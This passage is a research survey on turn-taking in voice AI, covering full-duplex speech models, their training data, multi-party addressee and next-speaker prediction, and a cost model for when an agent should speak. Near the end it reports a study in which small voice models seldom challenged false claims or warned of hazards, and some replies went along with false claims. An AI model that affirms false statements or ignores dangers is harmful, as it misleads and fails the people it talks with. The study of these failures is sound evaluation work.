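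"Let me check" serves the same purpose as the "uh" people say when they start a turn before they have finished planning it. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model cannot hide a response that is too slow, so they also had to speed up the larger model's searches and reasoning. A result can also arrive after the user has changed the question, and the voice model then has to detect that it no longer fits.

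The server that rebuilds separate messages from the continuous talk still has to find where turns end, though it can wait for more evidence. It treats the newest message as provisional, and the text, timing and speaker may change as more speech arrives. A user's "right" in the middle of a reply, for example, might be a backchannel or the start of an objection, and often only the next words show which it was. Once one party has held the floor for long enough, the server makes the message final. The server therefore keeps a quick version of the conversation, which can still change, for ChatGPT's display and a final version for the analytics logs.

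GPT-Live isn't turn-based, but OpenAI also offers turn detection with it for developers who still want explicit turns.

### What changed in Gemini Live

Google updated Gemini Live, its voice assistant, on 26 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things*, Gemini 3.5 Live replaced Gemini 3.1 Live. Google promised that the new model would better handle mid-sentence interruptions, live video, several languages in one conversation and the use of tools in the background. The technology site Thurrott reports that users could also delegate tasks by voice, such as managing a Gmail inbox.

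Gemini's version numbers are confusing. *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (Android Authority, 2026) describes a speech-recognition model that reached Gemini Live on the same day. Three weeks later, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two more models for live dialogue. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Live dialogue*, compares the 3.8 models with Gemini 3.1 and lists 3.5 only as a translation model.

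The newer models can work on a task in the background while they speak, and Google DeepMind advertises that they can distinguish speech directed at them from background chatter. Neither the company's product page nor TechRadar's report describes Gemini Live as full-duplex. Better handling of interruptions doesn't show that it is, because a turn-based system can also stop speaking when a detector picks up the user's voice.

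### Where the training data comes from

To learn when to overlap and when to hold back, a model needs recordings with each person on a separate channel. Most recordings mix everyone together. When two people talk at once in such a recording, software has trouble recovering what each of them said. Défossez and colleagues had 7 million hours of mixed audio but only 2,000 hours of conversation with separate channels, from a collection of telephone calls called Fisher. They trained Moshi in stages:

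| Data | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 7 million hours of mixed audio, mostly English | General ability to understand and produce speech |
| The same audio, with one speaker artificially separated from the rest | Practice with two streams |
| 2,000 hours of Fisher calls | Real pauses, overlaps and backchannels |
| More than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation | The role of an assistant, in one consistent voice |

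To separate the speakers artificially, the researchers used a program to work out who was speaking when, then chose one speaker and moved that person's speech to a separate channel. They considered this useful practice for the model but far from enough for it to learn natural conversation.

Fisher contains real overlap, but its speakers are randomly paired people discussing a set topic, and none is an assistant. Existing written examples of helpful answers were unsuitable because they contained web addresses, bullet points and other things nobody would say aloud. The researchers instead had a text model write conversations with short turns and backchannels, and used a speech synthesiser to speak both parts. They trained the synthesiser on another 170 hours of two-channel recordings.

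Roy and colleagues built PersonaPlex by fine-tuning Moshi on 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue. They simulated interruptions in some of it by starting the second turn before the first had ended. For the version they released, they added 1,217 hours of real phone conversations from the Fisher corpus. This version produced more backchannels and started speaking less often when the user paused mid-turn. The real conversations probably helped, but they also changed the synthetic voices and the speech synthesiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real conversations.

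### Asking people when the machine should speak

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *DUPLEXGEN* that neither recorded nor synthetic conversations show what people want from an assistant. Recorded conversations have natural timing but lack roles such as tutor or negotiator. Synthetic ones include such roles, but their makers place interruptions and backchannels by rule or by prompting a language model, usually without checking whether people would welcome them.

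Kim and colleagues took written dialogues from six tasks, rewrote them in a spoken style and marked places where a listener might act. They revealed the text piece by piece to 248 people, with five people judging each sample. At each marked place, participants chose whether the AI should keep listening, give a backchannel or take the floor.

The researchers kept the split of votes instead of only the majority choice. If three people choose listening, one a backchannel and one taking the floor, the target is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They trained a language model to reduce the difference between this split and its own prediction:

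*D* = Σₐ P(people choose *a*) × ln[P(people choose *a*) / P(model predicts *a*)]

For this target, a prediction of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives *D* ≈ 0.10. A prediction of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would usually lead the AI to take the floor, gives *D* ≈ 0.94.

People wanted the AI to take the floor more often, and to backchannel less, in negotiation, persuasion and competitive social chat than in tutoring, planning and interviews. Both differences were only about five percentage points. With only a prompt, a mid-sized model barely distinguished the two groups of tasks, but it came close to people's preferences after training on Switchboard and then on judgments about 1,395 places in conversations. Training on Switchboard alone gave worse predictions than training on the much smaller set of judgments, so natural conversation seems to be a poor guide to how people want an assistant to behave.

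Kim and colleagues then used the trained predictor to generate 1,623 hours of dialogue and trained PersonaPlex on it. Listeners rated the naturalness of the resulting models' turn-taking at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the original PersonaPlex and 3.48 for Moshi. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and in interviews the new models did no better than the original PersonaPlex. The approach also required a separate model for each task, so the study doesn't show that a single assistant can adapt its turn-taking to the situation.

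PersonaPlex also played the user in these tests. The researchers rejected OpenAI's older gpt-realtime for that role because it stopped talking whenever the other side gave a backchannel. Another limitation is that the original judgments were based on text, which left out intonation and the length of pauses.

### Teaching timing to an existing model

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, tried to avoid most of this training. They started with Qwen3-Omni, an open model that understands speech but takes turns. They left its 30 billion parameters unchanged and trained only 97 million added ones, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. A second, separately trained model turns the text output into speech.

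Like Moshi, the system runs in steps of 80 ms. At each one, the language model produces a piece of a word or a token for timing. Fixed rules limit its choice:

| Current state | What the model may choose |
|---|---|
| Silent | Stay silent, or take the floor |
| Speaking | Say the next piece of a word, pause for a set time, or yield the floor |
| Pausing within its own turn | Nothing, until the pause is over |

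These rules prevent a stray word while the model is supposed to be listening, but it still has to learn when to speak. It was trained in four stages, learning first to read the codec's tokens, then to time its own pauses, then to handle two channels, and finally to deal with overlap. In the later stages, Chen and colleagues penalised it for departing from the words its earlier version would have chosen, so that it could learn new timing without losing much of what it knew.

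To simulate interruptions, the researchers moved a user's next question forward so that it started partway through the model's answer. The answer broke off after about a second of overlap. For backchannels, they had only 701 dialogues and repeated each one eight times. They also found that the model had to train with background noise, because a microphone never records complete silence. On a small set of questions, a version trained on clean audio scored 4.31 out of 5 in clean conditions but only 1.10 with faint room noise.

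The table compares the finished system with the other research models on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recorded and synthetic test situations. The first column gives the takeover rate, which is how often the model took the floor when a recorded speaker had only paused. A language model graded the relevance of the replies.

| Model | Takeover rate in pauses | Delay after a finished turn (ms) | Relevance after an interruption (0–5) | Backchannels per minute |
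|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 265 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| PersonaPlex, research version | 66% | 70 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| PersonaPlex, released version | 43% | 170 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 27% | 440 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Chen and colleagues' system interrupted pauses less often than the other models, but it still broke into more than a quarter of them. Their own comparison used the research version of PersonaPlex, and their system's advantage over the released version is smaller. Their system was also the slowest, with a delay of 440 ms, about twice the usual human gap. The shortest delay isn't necessarily the best, since PersonaPlex's 70 ms is faster than most human replies.

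The low relevance score is a more serious weakness, since a user who interrupts usually wants something different from what the model was saying. Although the system receives everything the user says while it is speaking, it responded to only 42% of interruptions in another version of the test. Freeze-Omni, an earlier system that also left its language model unchanged, responded to 72%. A system should normally carry on after a user's backchannel, but this system resumed what it had been saying in only 24% of cases, compared with 80% for Freeze-Omni. It gave more backchannels than PersonaPlex, but PersonaPlex's timing was closer to people's.

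A small laboratory could afford this training, but Chen and colleagues make clear that only the adaptation was inexpensive. Qwen3-Omni had already been trained on large amounts of audio, and the speech model was derived from PersonaPlex, which was itself derived from Moshi.

### What continuous listening costs

A system like Moshi must process each 80 ms of sound in no more than 80 ms, even when nobody is talking. If processing took 90 ms, the system would fall 10 ms further behind at every step and would be one second late after eight seconds of sound.

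That limits the size of the live model. Pike writes in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* that voice applications generally use rather small models so that they can respond fast enough, and that ChatGPT's earlier voice mode was far less capable than the best text models of mid-2026. Thinking Machines' model has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them at a time, and the company's larger models were too slow for live conversation. Delegation compensates for this only when the live model identifies a question as hard. When it fails to, the user gets the smaller model's answer.

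Silence also uses up a model's memory. Moshi can take account of 3,000 steps, which is four minutes of conversation, including any silence. Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions remain difficult. In GPT-Live, the server shortens the context when it grows too large. Because this takes time, the current copy of the model keeps talking while a second copy loads the shortened version. Both copies run in parallel for a moment before the server switches to the second.

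Delays matter more for sound than for text. If sound arrives late, the transport software that OpenAI uses can stretch the sound it already has to cover the gap, then play slightly faster to catch up. This hides small irregularities, but Thinking Machines warns that its own system gets significantly worse on a poor connection. Before launch, OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside the old system on some real calls. It found that distant servers added delay at several points, and that the number of calls it could handle depended on more than its graphics processors, because every open call sends sound continuously. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for the voice model, plus extra for the model behind it.

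Full-duplex models are also harder to moderate. A company can check a written reply before showing it, but a full-duplex model's words reach the user almost as soon as the model produces them. A check that needs the whole sentence runs after the user has heard the beginning. OpenAI's safeguards therefore act while GPT-Live is speaking. They can steer it towards a safer response, add a warning or a source of help, or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Where safety checks rely on the rebuilt messages, an early check may use an unfinished sentence or attribute it to the wrong speaker.

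Thinking Machines focused on training the model itself to refuse. It generated spoken examples of refusals and used an automated system to probe the model over long conversations. The model refused 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, but that test was in writing and did not involve stopping a spoken answer partway through.

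## Working out who is addressed and who speaks next in a group

The voice systems described so far each talk with one user, so when the user finishes, the assistant can assume that the words were meant for it and that it should speak next. With a third person in the room, it can't assume either, because an utterance may be meant for one listener, several or everyone, and anyone present may speak next.

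### Kinds of listener

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in 1981 that "speaker" and "hearer" are too crude for conversations like these. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, recounts how Goffman split the hearer into several roles. They depend on whether somebody is an accepted member of the conversation, which Goffman called being ratified, and whether the speaker is addressing that person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a table in a café, and Ana asks Ben a question:

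| Role | Person |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Ana |
| Addressee | Ben |
| Other ratified listener | Cleo |
| Overhearer | A waiter clearing the next table |

Ana can see the waiter, so the waiter is a bystander. Someone listening unnoticed behind a partition would be an eavesdropper. Goffman also divided the speaker into roles. *Participation framework*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Conversation Analysis, lists roles including the animator, who utters the words, and the author, who composed them. An assistant that reads Ana's message aloud to Ben is only the animator.

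All three listeners hear the same question, but Ben is expected to answer it, Cleo may join in afterwards, and the waiter should normally do neither. A voice assistant on a kitchen counter often moves between these roles. It is the addressee of "set a timer" and an overhearer of the argument that follows. It can't simply ignore talk meant for others, because it may need something it overheard to answer a later request.

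### How a speaker selects one listener

The first of the 1974 rules lets a speaker select who goes next, usually by directing a question at that person. *Selecting next speaker* (Lerner, 2003) examines how the main ways of directing an utterance depend on the situation. Gaze works only if people see it, while a name works even if nobody is looking. *The Role of Eye Gaze in Regulating Turn Taking in Conversations*, a review, reports Lerner's finding that a listener who misses the speaker's look may take a turn meant for somebody else.

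The content of a question can also select a person. If everyone present knows who had the interview, a speaker can ask that person "How did the interview go?" without naming or looking at them.

Listeners who are not being addressed follow these cues closely. Holler and Kendrick (2015), in *Unaddressed participants’ gaze in multi-person interaction*, tracked people's eyes during conversations between three English speakers. According to the review, when one person asked another a question, the third person most often shifted their gaze to the answerer about 50 ms before the question ended. Eye movements take time to plan, so the third person must have worked out who would answer even earlier.

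Gaze is harder to interpret in long turns. A speaker telling a story to two people usually can't look at both at once, so they alternate between the two. *Gaze, addressee selection and turn-taking in three-party interaction* (2018) therefore treats choosing an addressee and choosing the next speaker as related but separate tasks. A glance in the middle of a story may include someone in the audience without selecting them to speak next. In *Turn-allocation and gaze*, Auer (2021) argues that the first turn-taking rule needs revising because gaze is one of the main ways people allocate turns.

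When the speaker doesn't select anyone, the person who spoke just before them is still often the best single guess for who speaks next, but any other listener may start first.

### Competition and splitting

The turn goes to whoever starts first, so two listeners may start together. In a recording that Sacks and colleagues discuss, a park keeper can't remember the name for the dogs that pull sleighs. A tourist suggests "Huskies", and the keeper and an old man repeat the word at the same moment.

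*The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* discusses a similar case from a dinner party. Kathy is describing hand-weaving, and when she says "you know", Dave and Rubin both start to speak. Dave stops, and Rubin finishes a question. Both men had timed the end of Kathy's turn correctly, but apparently neither had predicted that the other would speak.

Competition also shortens the gaps that researchers measure. As Holler, Alday and colleagues (2021), in *Competition Reduces Response Times in Multiparty Conversation*, explain, the recorded gap in a group is the gap left by the fastest person. Suppose each listener has a 50% chance of being ready to start within 200 ms. With *n* listeners who act independently,

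P(someone starts within 200 ms) = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

This gives 50% with one listener and 87.5% with three, although no individual is any faster. Real listeners influence each other, so the effect won't be exactly this size, but it still puts a slow agent at a serious disadvantage. The voice agents in the freight test typically took two to three seconds to reply, so in a lively group they would rarely get a turn unless somebody selected them.

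Dourado, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation*, looked for visible signs of this competition in free conversation between four people. They used everyone's gaze and the speaker's loudness in the three seconds before a change of speaker to predict whether the change would involve a gap or an overlap. Their model scored 0.76 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, and it did about as well in background noise. Gaze evidently contains some information about how people are preparing to speak, though this model did not predict who would speak next.

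A group of four or more can also split into separate conversations. The bias towards the previous speaker makes this more likely, because when two people keep answering each other, the others are free to talk among themselves. The turn-taking rules then apply separately within each conversation. Software that assumes there is only one conversation would record constant overlap and might classify it all as interruption. It might similarly confuse the threads in a written group chat.

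### A four-person exchange

In this invented exchange, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are planning a weekend at a cottage that belongs to Cleo's sister. Ben and Ana speak lines 7 and 8 at the same time.

| Line | Speaker | Words | Addressee | Expected next speaker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Dev, can you still drive on Friday? | Dev | Dev | A name and a question |
| 2 | Dev | Yes, if we leave after five. | Ana, though it concerns everyone | Anyone, perhaps Ana | An answer is for the person who asked, but it selects nobody. Ana was the previous speaker. |
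| 3 | Ben | After five? | Dev | Dev | A short query about what Dev has just said |
| 4 | Dev | I'm at work until half past four. | Ben | Anyone, perhaps Ben | The same as for line 2 |
| 5 | Ana | Did you ask your sister about the keys? | Cleo | Cleo | Ana is looking at Cleo, and all four know whose sister owns the cottage. |
| 6 | Cleo | She's leaving them under the mat. | Ana, though it concerns everyone | Anyone, perhaps Ana | The same as for line 2 |
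| 7 | Ben | Cleo's sister lost them last year. | Dev | Dev | Ben has turned to Dev and lowered his voice. |
| 8 | Ana | Is there any food there? | Cleo | Cleo | Ana is still looking at Cleo, and the question follows from Cleo's answer. |

The people in the room can easily tell who is being addressed in line 5, but this is hard to work out from a transcript of these eight lines alone. The word "you" could mean any of three people, and Dev, who has just spoken, would be a reasonable guess. Line 7 contains a name, but it belongs to someone Ben is talking about. By then the group has split, and Dev is expected to speak next only because nobody else is in that conversation with Ben.

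In line 2, the addressee and the next speaker turn out to be different people, so a system has to predict them separately.

### Tests on recorded meetings

*Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (Jin, Yen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work on text. Ouchi and Tsuboi (2016) had a model identify the addressee and choose a suitable response at the same time, and found that it did better when it explicitly represented who had been talking to whom. Penzo and colleagues (2024) found large language models less reliable at identifying addressees than at choosing responses, especially when the text did not make the addressee explicit.

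In June 2026, researchers from the Japanese company NTT and Carnegie Mellon University compared several kinds of model with people. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, used ten recorded meetings from the AMI corpus, in which four people play members of a design team. After each utterance, a model had to predict:

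1. the addressee, who could be any of the four participants, the group or nobody in particular;
2. who would speak next, with more than one answer allowed.

The second answer also showed whether the model expected the same speaker to continue. Fukuda and colleagues used F1 to score predictions of the next speaker, but only where the speaker actually changed. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of named candidates who did speak next and *R* is the share of actual next speakers whom the model named. Naming everybody gives a perfect *R* but a low *P*.

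Twelve people did the same tasks on two of the meetings. They watched a video that stopped after every utterance.

| Data | Predictor | Addressee (accuracy) | Change of speaker (accuracy) | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten meetings, 4,051 utterances | Simple baseline | 47.6% | 63.7% | 25.0% |
| | Support vector machine, an older kind of classifier | 56.4% | 66.5% | 40.1% |
| | Qwen3-14B, text only | 52.3% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
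| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, sound and video | 55.7% | 68.3% | 47.7% |
| Two meetings, 347 utterances | Simple baseline | 28.4% | 64.6% | 25.0% |
| | People | 66.6% | 75.0% | 60.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, sound and video | 61.4% | 69.8% | 57.7% |

The baseline always labels the addressee as "group", always predicts a change of speaker, and picks the next speaker at random. The two sets of meetings differ, so only scores from the same set are comparable. For instance, the baseline does much worse at identifying the addressee in the two meetings because people in them spoke to individuals more often.

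The classifier used only the identities of the current and previous speakers and a few features of the words, such as whether they included "you". It still predicted the next speaker well above chance, as would be expected if the turn tends to return to the previous speaker. It also did better than every language model at identifying the addressee in the ten meetings.

People were significantly better than Gemini and Qwen3-14B at identifying addressees and predicting changes of speaker. Qwen3-14B beat them at predicting the next speaker, although it had no video or audio of the meeting. That comparison favours the model, because it had a written record of what everyone had said and could reason through it at length, while the people relied on memory. They were also not native speakers of English, and a fixed camera gave them a worse view than someone at the table would have had. The models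 were far from the best available by late 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

### Adding social relationships

A person in a meeting or a family knows how the others are related, which a transcript often leaves out. Jin and colleagues tested whether supplying this information helps. They used 8,978 utterances from Chinese television dramas and 2,587 from English-language series, and gave four language models the dialogue so far in one of three conditions:

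- no social information;
- rank only, such as superior, peer or inferior;
- specific relationships, such as parent and child.

On the Chinese scripts, GPT-5 mini identified the exact set of addressees for 73.2% of utterances when given no social information, 79.3% when given rank and 79.5% when given relationships. The other three models also improved, though Qwen3-32B gained less than one percentage point. On the English scripts, those three improved and GPT-5 mini barely changed.

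Information about relationships helped most where a speaker used a role such as "Mum" or "boss". Three of the models gained seven to eight points on these utterances in the Chinese scripts. Every model did worst on utterances that mentioned somebody other than the addressee, like line 7 in the cottage exchange. Most utterances contained no explicit reference to an addressee (71% in the Chinese scripts and 79% in the English ones).

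The researchers also asked the models whether each participant could plausibly speak next. When told how the participants were related, GPT-5 mini accepted the actual next speaker in 84.6% of cases on the Chinese scripts, up from 80.6% without this information. It still accepted 66.4% of the other candidates, down from 70.4%, but some of them could reasonably have spoken, so accepting them was not always a mistake. On the English scripts, gpt-oss-120b accepted almost everybody, which would not help an agent choose the next speaker.

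Training two of the models on the task raised their scores, and adding social information raised them another six to nine points. But the same characters recur in the training and test scenes, so the models may have learned how particular characters talk to each other. Television dialogue also has fewer hesitations and less overlap than real conversation.

### An assistant among several people

*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex systems that had to act on their judgement of who was being addressed, rather than just label utterances in a transcript. In its 2,000 scenes, three or four people talk in the presence of a voice assistant called Aria. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scripts, and a speech synthesiser spoke them. Each system received a spoken instruction to respond only when someone addressed Aria directly, then the continuous sound of the room, with no transcript,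 speaker names or turn boundaries.

In one scene, four classmates compare the prices of three places to eat, and one of them asks Aria which is cheapest. For the rest of the scene, Aria should stay silent while they talk about Aria, ask Siri a question, tease each other and think aloud. In a further test, someone asks Aria whether the taco place takes cards, then remembers the answer and says so three seconds later. Aria should start to answer and then stop.

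The table gives results for six of the eight systems, in scenes where the main request included Aria's name.

| System | Started to respond within 5 seconds of the request | Answer correct, when it spoke | Stayed silent when it should | Stopped when a person settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 94.8% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 56.3% |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 83.2% | 23.4% | 60.3% | 36.3% |
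| Voila | 80.2% | 1.2% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| PersonaPlex | 75.6% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Moshi | 63.4% | 1.4% | 27.5% | 19.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.5% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 6.5% |

A system that never spoke would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the third. Freeze-Omni comes close to that, so its high score for silence is weak evidence that it recognised the addressee. PersonaPlex, by contrast, talked through almost everything. The last column covers only occasions when a system had begun its answer after the question and was still speaking when the person settled it. PersonaPlex had just 76 of these, compared with 1,661 for MiniCPM-o.

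Moshi broke into 73% of requests to other devices, 79% of requests to people and 77% of remarks that people made to themselves, so its behaviour hardly depended on the addressee. MiniCPM-o broke into only 5%, 3% and 5%, and responded to about 95% of requests meant for Aria. At least one openly available system could therefore usually tell which requests were meant for Aria, though more than half of its answers were wrong. In the restaurant scene, a variant of Moshi answered the question about a bus journey that was meant for Siri: "From campus to Ninth and Pine takes about fifteen minutes."

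Each scene also had a second version in which the main request left out Aria's name. In the restaurant scene, the speaker says that "you" have been keeping track of the prices. None of the eight systems responded significantly more or less often to these requests. For most of them, this probably means the name made no difference, since they also spoke when nobody wanted them to. MiniCPM-o may have been using other clues. For example, requests to Aria tend to ask for a comparison or a calculation, which people might not ask of each other in the same way.

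Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts of the same scenes, with every speaker labelled. It responded to 94.7% of requests that included the name Aria, but only 30.4% of those that didn't. Student reviewers had checked 50 of the unnamed requests and agreed that all of them were for Aria. The model may have treated the instruction about being addressed directly as requiring its name.

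All the conversations were synthetic, and anyone can download the speech systems that were used. The results therefore don't show how well GPT-Live or Gemini Live follows a group, though Google DeepMind claims that its newer models can recognise speech directed at them.

### Where the errors come from

Several different problems can produce the same wrong answer. The clearest evidence comes from changing what a model receives.

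Qwen3-14B worked only from text, without sound or video. When Fukuda and colleagues added human-made labels showing where each speaker was looking, its F1 score for predicting the next speaker rose from 51.1% to 67.7%. For line 5 of the cottage exchange, such a label would show the speaker looking at Cleo.

By contrast, adding the raw sound and video lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 64.8% with text alone to 57.7%. Adding the gaze labels to the full recording raised it to 62.6%, although the video already showed the speakers' faces. The Gemini scores come from only 347 utterances, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. But they suggest that the model was poor at working out from the video where people were looking.

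**Speech attributed to the wrong person.** In the meeting and television tests, the researchers told the models who was speaking. A real assistant often has to work that out from one microphone. If it mistook Cleo's answer about the keys for Dev's, it would also conclude that Ana had asked Dev, and its record of the conversation would be wrong from then on.

Errors in the transcribed words seem to matter less. Fukuda and colleagues replaced the manual transcripts with automatic ones that had a word error rate of 24%. Qwen3-14B's score for identifying addressees fell by only about one point, and its score for predicting the next speaker did not change. Many of the errors were missing fillers such as "um". However, each person wore a separate headset, so the speaker labels stayed correct.

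In continuous recordings, the system must also find the changes of speaker. Patamia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction*, studied web videos such as debates and talk shows, with an average of 6.5 speakers in the test recordings. Their system was much better at spotting moments when the turn might pass to someone else than at confirming that it had passed and exactly when. In a group, a new voice may be a backchannel or a brief aside, after which the first speaker carries on.

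The *Duplex-MPE* systems received all the voices mixed into one stream, so they may have confused the speakers too. Ma and colleagues did not test this separately. Given labelled text, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 90.4% of the named requests it responded to, twice the rate of MiniCPM-o, which worked from sound. But Gemini is also a much stronger model.

When Fukuda and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, Qwen3-14B's score for predicting the next speaker fell from 51.1% to 36.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 57.7% to 25.7%, about the level of guessing. Qwen3-14B kept getting better at identifying addressees and next speakers until it had about 40 previous utterances, but it needed only five to predict whether the speaker would change.

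A model can have the context and still use it poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 70% of the unnamed requests to Aria even though it had every word and every speaker's label. A larger model may not help either. Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B on addressees because it more often named an individual when the speaker was addressing the whole group. Ma and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o's accuracy on named requests fell over long conversations, from 48.9% for the earliest third to 43.2% for the latest.

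People also find some cases ambiguous. In the meeting study, people's agreement with each other was 0.67 on addressees and 0.48 on the next speaker, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they could not always settle on one person, the researchers allowed several answers. People did somewhat worse when the speaker changed often and when all four participants spoke about equally. Gemini tended to do poorly in the same stretches of the meetings.

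Even the labels treated as correct can be uncertain. Patamia and colleagues used fixed timing rules to label what happened at each change of voice, then had people check 300 clips. The people agreed with the detailed labels in 75% of cases, and in 86% when judging only whether a new speaker had taken the floor.

Some of this uncertainty will remain however good the models become. After Dev says "Yes, if we leave after five", nobody has been selected, so the next speaker is whoever starts first. An agent joining in at this point can estimate how likely each person is to speak, but it also has to be ready to give way if Ben starts before it does.

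## Deciding whether to speak or stay silent

After an agent works out who may speak next, it must still decide whether to speak. People often stay silent when they could speak, whereas a chat model normally replies every time. To stay silent as people do, an agent needs the option not to reply and some basis for choosing it.

### When speaking is worth the risk

Suppose an agent could contribute something, and *p* is the probability that the others want it. An unwanted contribution has a cost *c*, such as a lost train of thought. Staying silent when people wanted the contribution has a cost *m*. If speaking and staying silent at the right times cost nothing, the expected costs are:

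- speaking: (1 − *p*) × *c*
- staying silent: *p* × *m*

Speaking is better when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pm*. Adding *pc* to both sides gives *c* < *p*(*c* + *m*), so the agent should speak when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

Suppose an agent is listening to friends chat about restaurants and knows one restaurant's opening hours. If breaking in needlessly is three times as bad as leaving the fact out, then *c* = 3 and *m* = 1, and the agent should speak only when *p* is above 0.75. At *p* = 0.6, the friends would probably welcome the fact, but speaking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and silence has one of 0.6, so the agent should stay quiet.

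For a safety warning, by contrast, failing to speak is worse than speaking unnecessarily. With *c* = 1 and *m* = 3, the threshold for speaking falls to 0.25. At the same *p* of 0.6, the expected loss is now 0.4 for speaking and 1.8 for staying silent. A model that always replies behaves as if *c* were zero.

Even with a low threshold, most alarms may not justify speaking, because real dangers are rare. Suppose one remark in a thousand describes a danger, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless remarks. In 100,000 remarks, it flags 90 dangers and 999 harmless remarks, so *p* for a flagged remark is only about 0.08. The agent should speak only if a missed warning does more than eleven times as much harm as a needless one.

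The rule also treats each moment as the last chance to speak. Usually another opening comes within seconds, and *m* is then only the harm caused by the delay. An agent can wait until the speaker finishes to correct a wrong date, but it should interrupt to warn of a pan on fire. An agent with a screen can also lower *c* by showing a note instead of talking.

### What prompts a voice model to speak up

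When people speak up without being asked, they are often responding to something the other person has just said, such as a mistake or a dangerous plan. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged et al., 2026) tests whether full-duplex models also speak up in such cases.

The researchers wrote 40 monologues about everyday topics, typically 50 seconds long. For each topic, they made ten versions that differed only in one utterance, the trigger. A synthetic voice read each version and, except in the silence condition, kept talking immediately after the trigger. Since any pause gives a listener a chance to speak, the researchers shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds. They counted how often a model started a stretch of at least four words within four seconds of the trigger.

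The table shows the results for the basic version of each of the five model families.

| Trigger | Moshi | PersonaPlex | VoiceChat | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Direct question to the model | 15% | 34% | 0% | 1% | 35% |
| The same request as a statement | 17% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Rhetorical question | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
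| Speaker can't recall a word | 8% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| False claim | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Previous sentence repeated | 10% | 14% | 0% | 1% | 38% |
| Imminent dangerous action | 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| "That's all from me", then more talk | 7% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Neutral sentence, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | 20% | 98% | 68% |

Moshi and PersonaPlex were more likely to start speaking after a direct question, but hardly more likely after a rhetorical one, so they responded to being addressed, not just to the form of a question. False claims had almost no effect. PersonaPlex's rate of speaking up rose by six percentage points after a hazard, but by seven when the speaker said "that's all from me" and carried on. MiniCPM-o and VoiceChat spoke almost only after a silence. Raon-SpeechChat's rates were high because it talked through much of each monologue, whatever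 the trigger.

The one exception was when the speaker forgot a word, which more than doubled PersonaPlex's rate. The rate rose from 1% to 19% in a version of PersonaPlex trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. But a speaker searching for a word invites help, unlike one who confidently makes a false claim.

A trigger might also make speech more likely without making the model actually start. To check, Peng and colleagues used the padding tokens that fill the text streams of Moshi and PersonaPlex between words. The probability of producing a word at each step is

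P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding)

In the two seconds after a direct question, this probability was higher than after a neutral sentence, by 0.13 in Moshi and 0.07 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it was slightly lower in both.

The researchers then tested whether the models had lacked an opening to speak or permission to interrupt. When 1.5 seconds of silence followed every trigger, PersonaPlex spoke in 79% of the trials with false claims and 82% of those with hazards, but also in 83% of those with neutral sentences. Only Moshi showed a difference, speaking in 21% of trials with false claims, 21% with hazards and 12% with neutral sentences. In other trials, the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt immediately if they said anything wrong or mentioned doing something unsafe. The rates after false claims and hazards stayed within three percentage points of the neutral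 rate.

In the last experiment, the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the trigger, which handed the floor to the model. PersonaPlex replied almost every time, and Moshi in just under half of the trials with false claims or hazards. Another language model judged the replies:

| | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to direct questions that addressed the question | 74% | 82% |
| Replies to false claims that challenged or doubted the claim | 14% | 15% |
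| Replies to hazards that gave a warning or a safer alternative | 4% | 7% |

Most of the other replies continued the topic, and some went along with the false claim. Better timing alone would not make these two models useful in an emergency. Peng and colleagues do not establish whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and don't act on it. Both models are fairly small, so they may lack the information needed to identify a false claim. GPT-Live was not tested, but its access to a larger model might help it identify false claims.

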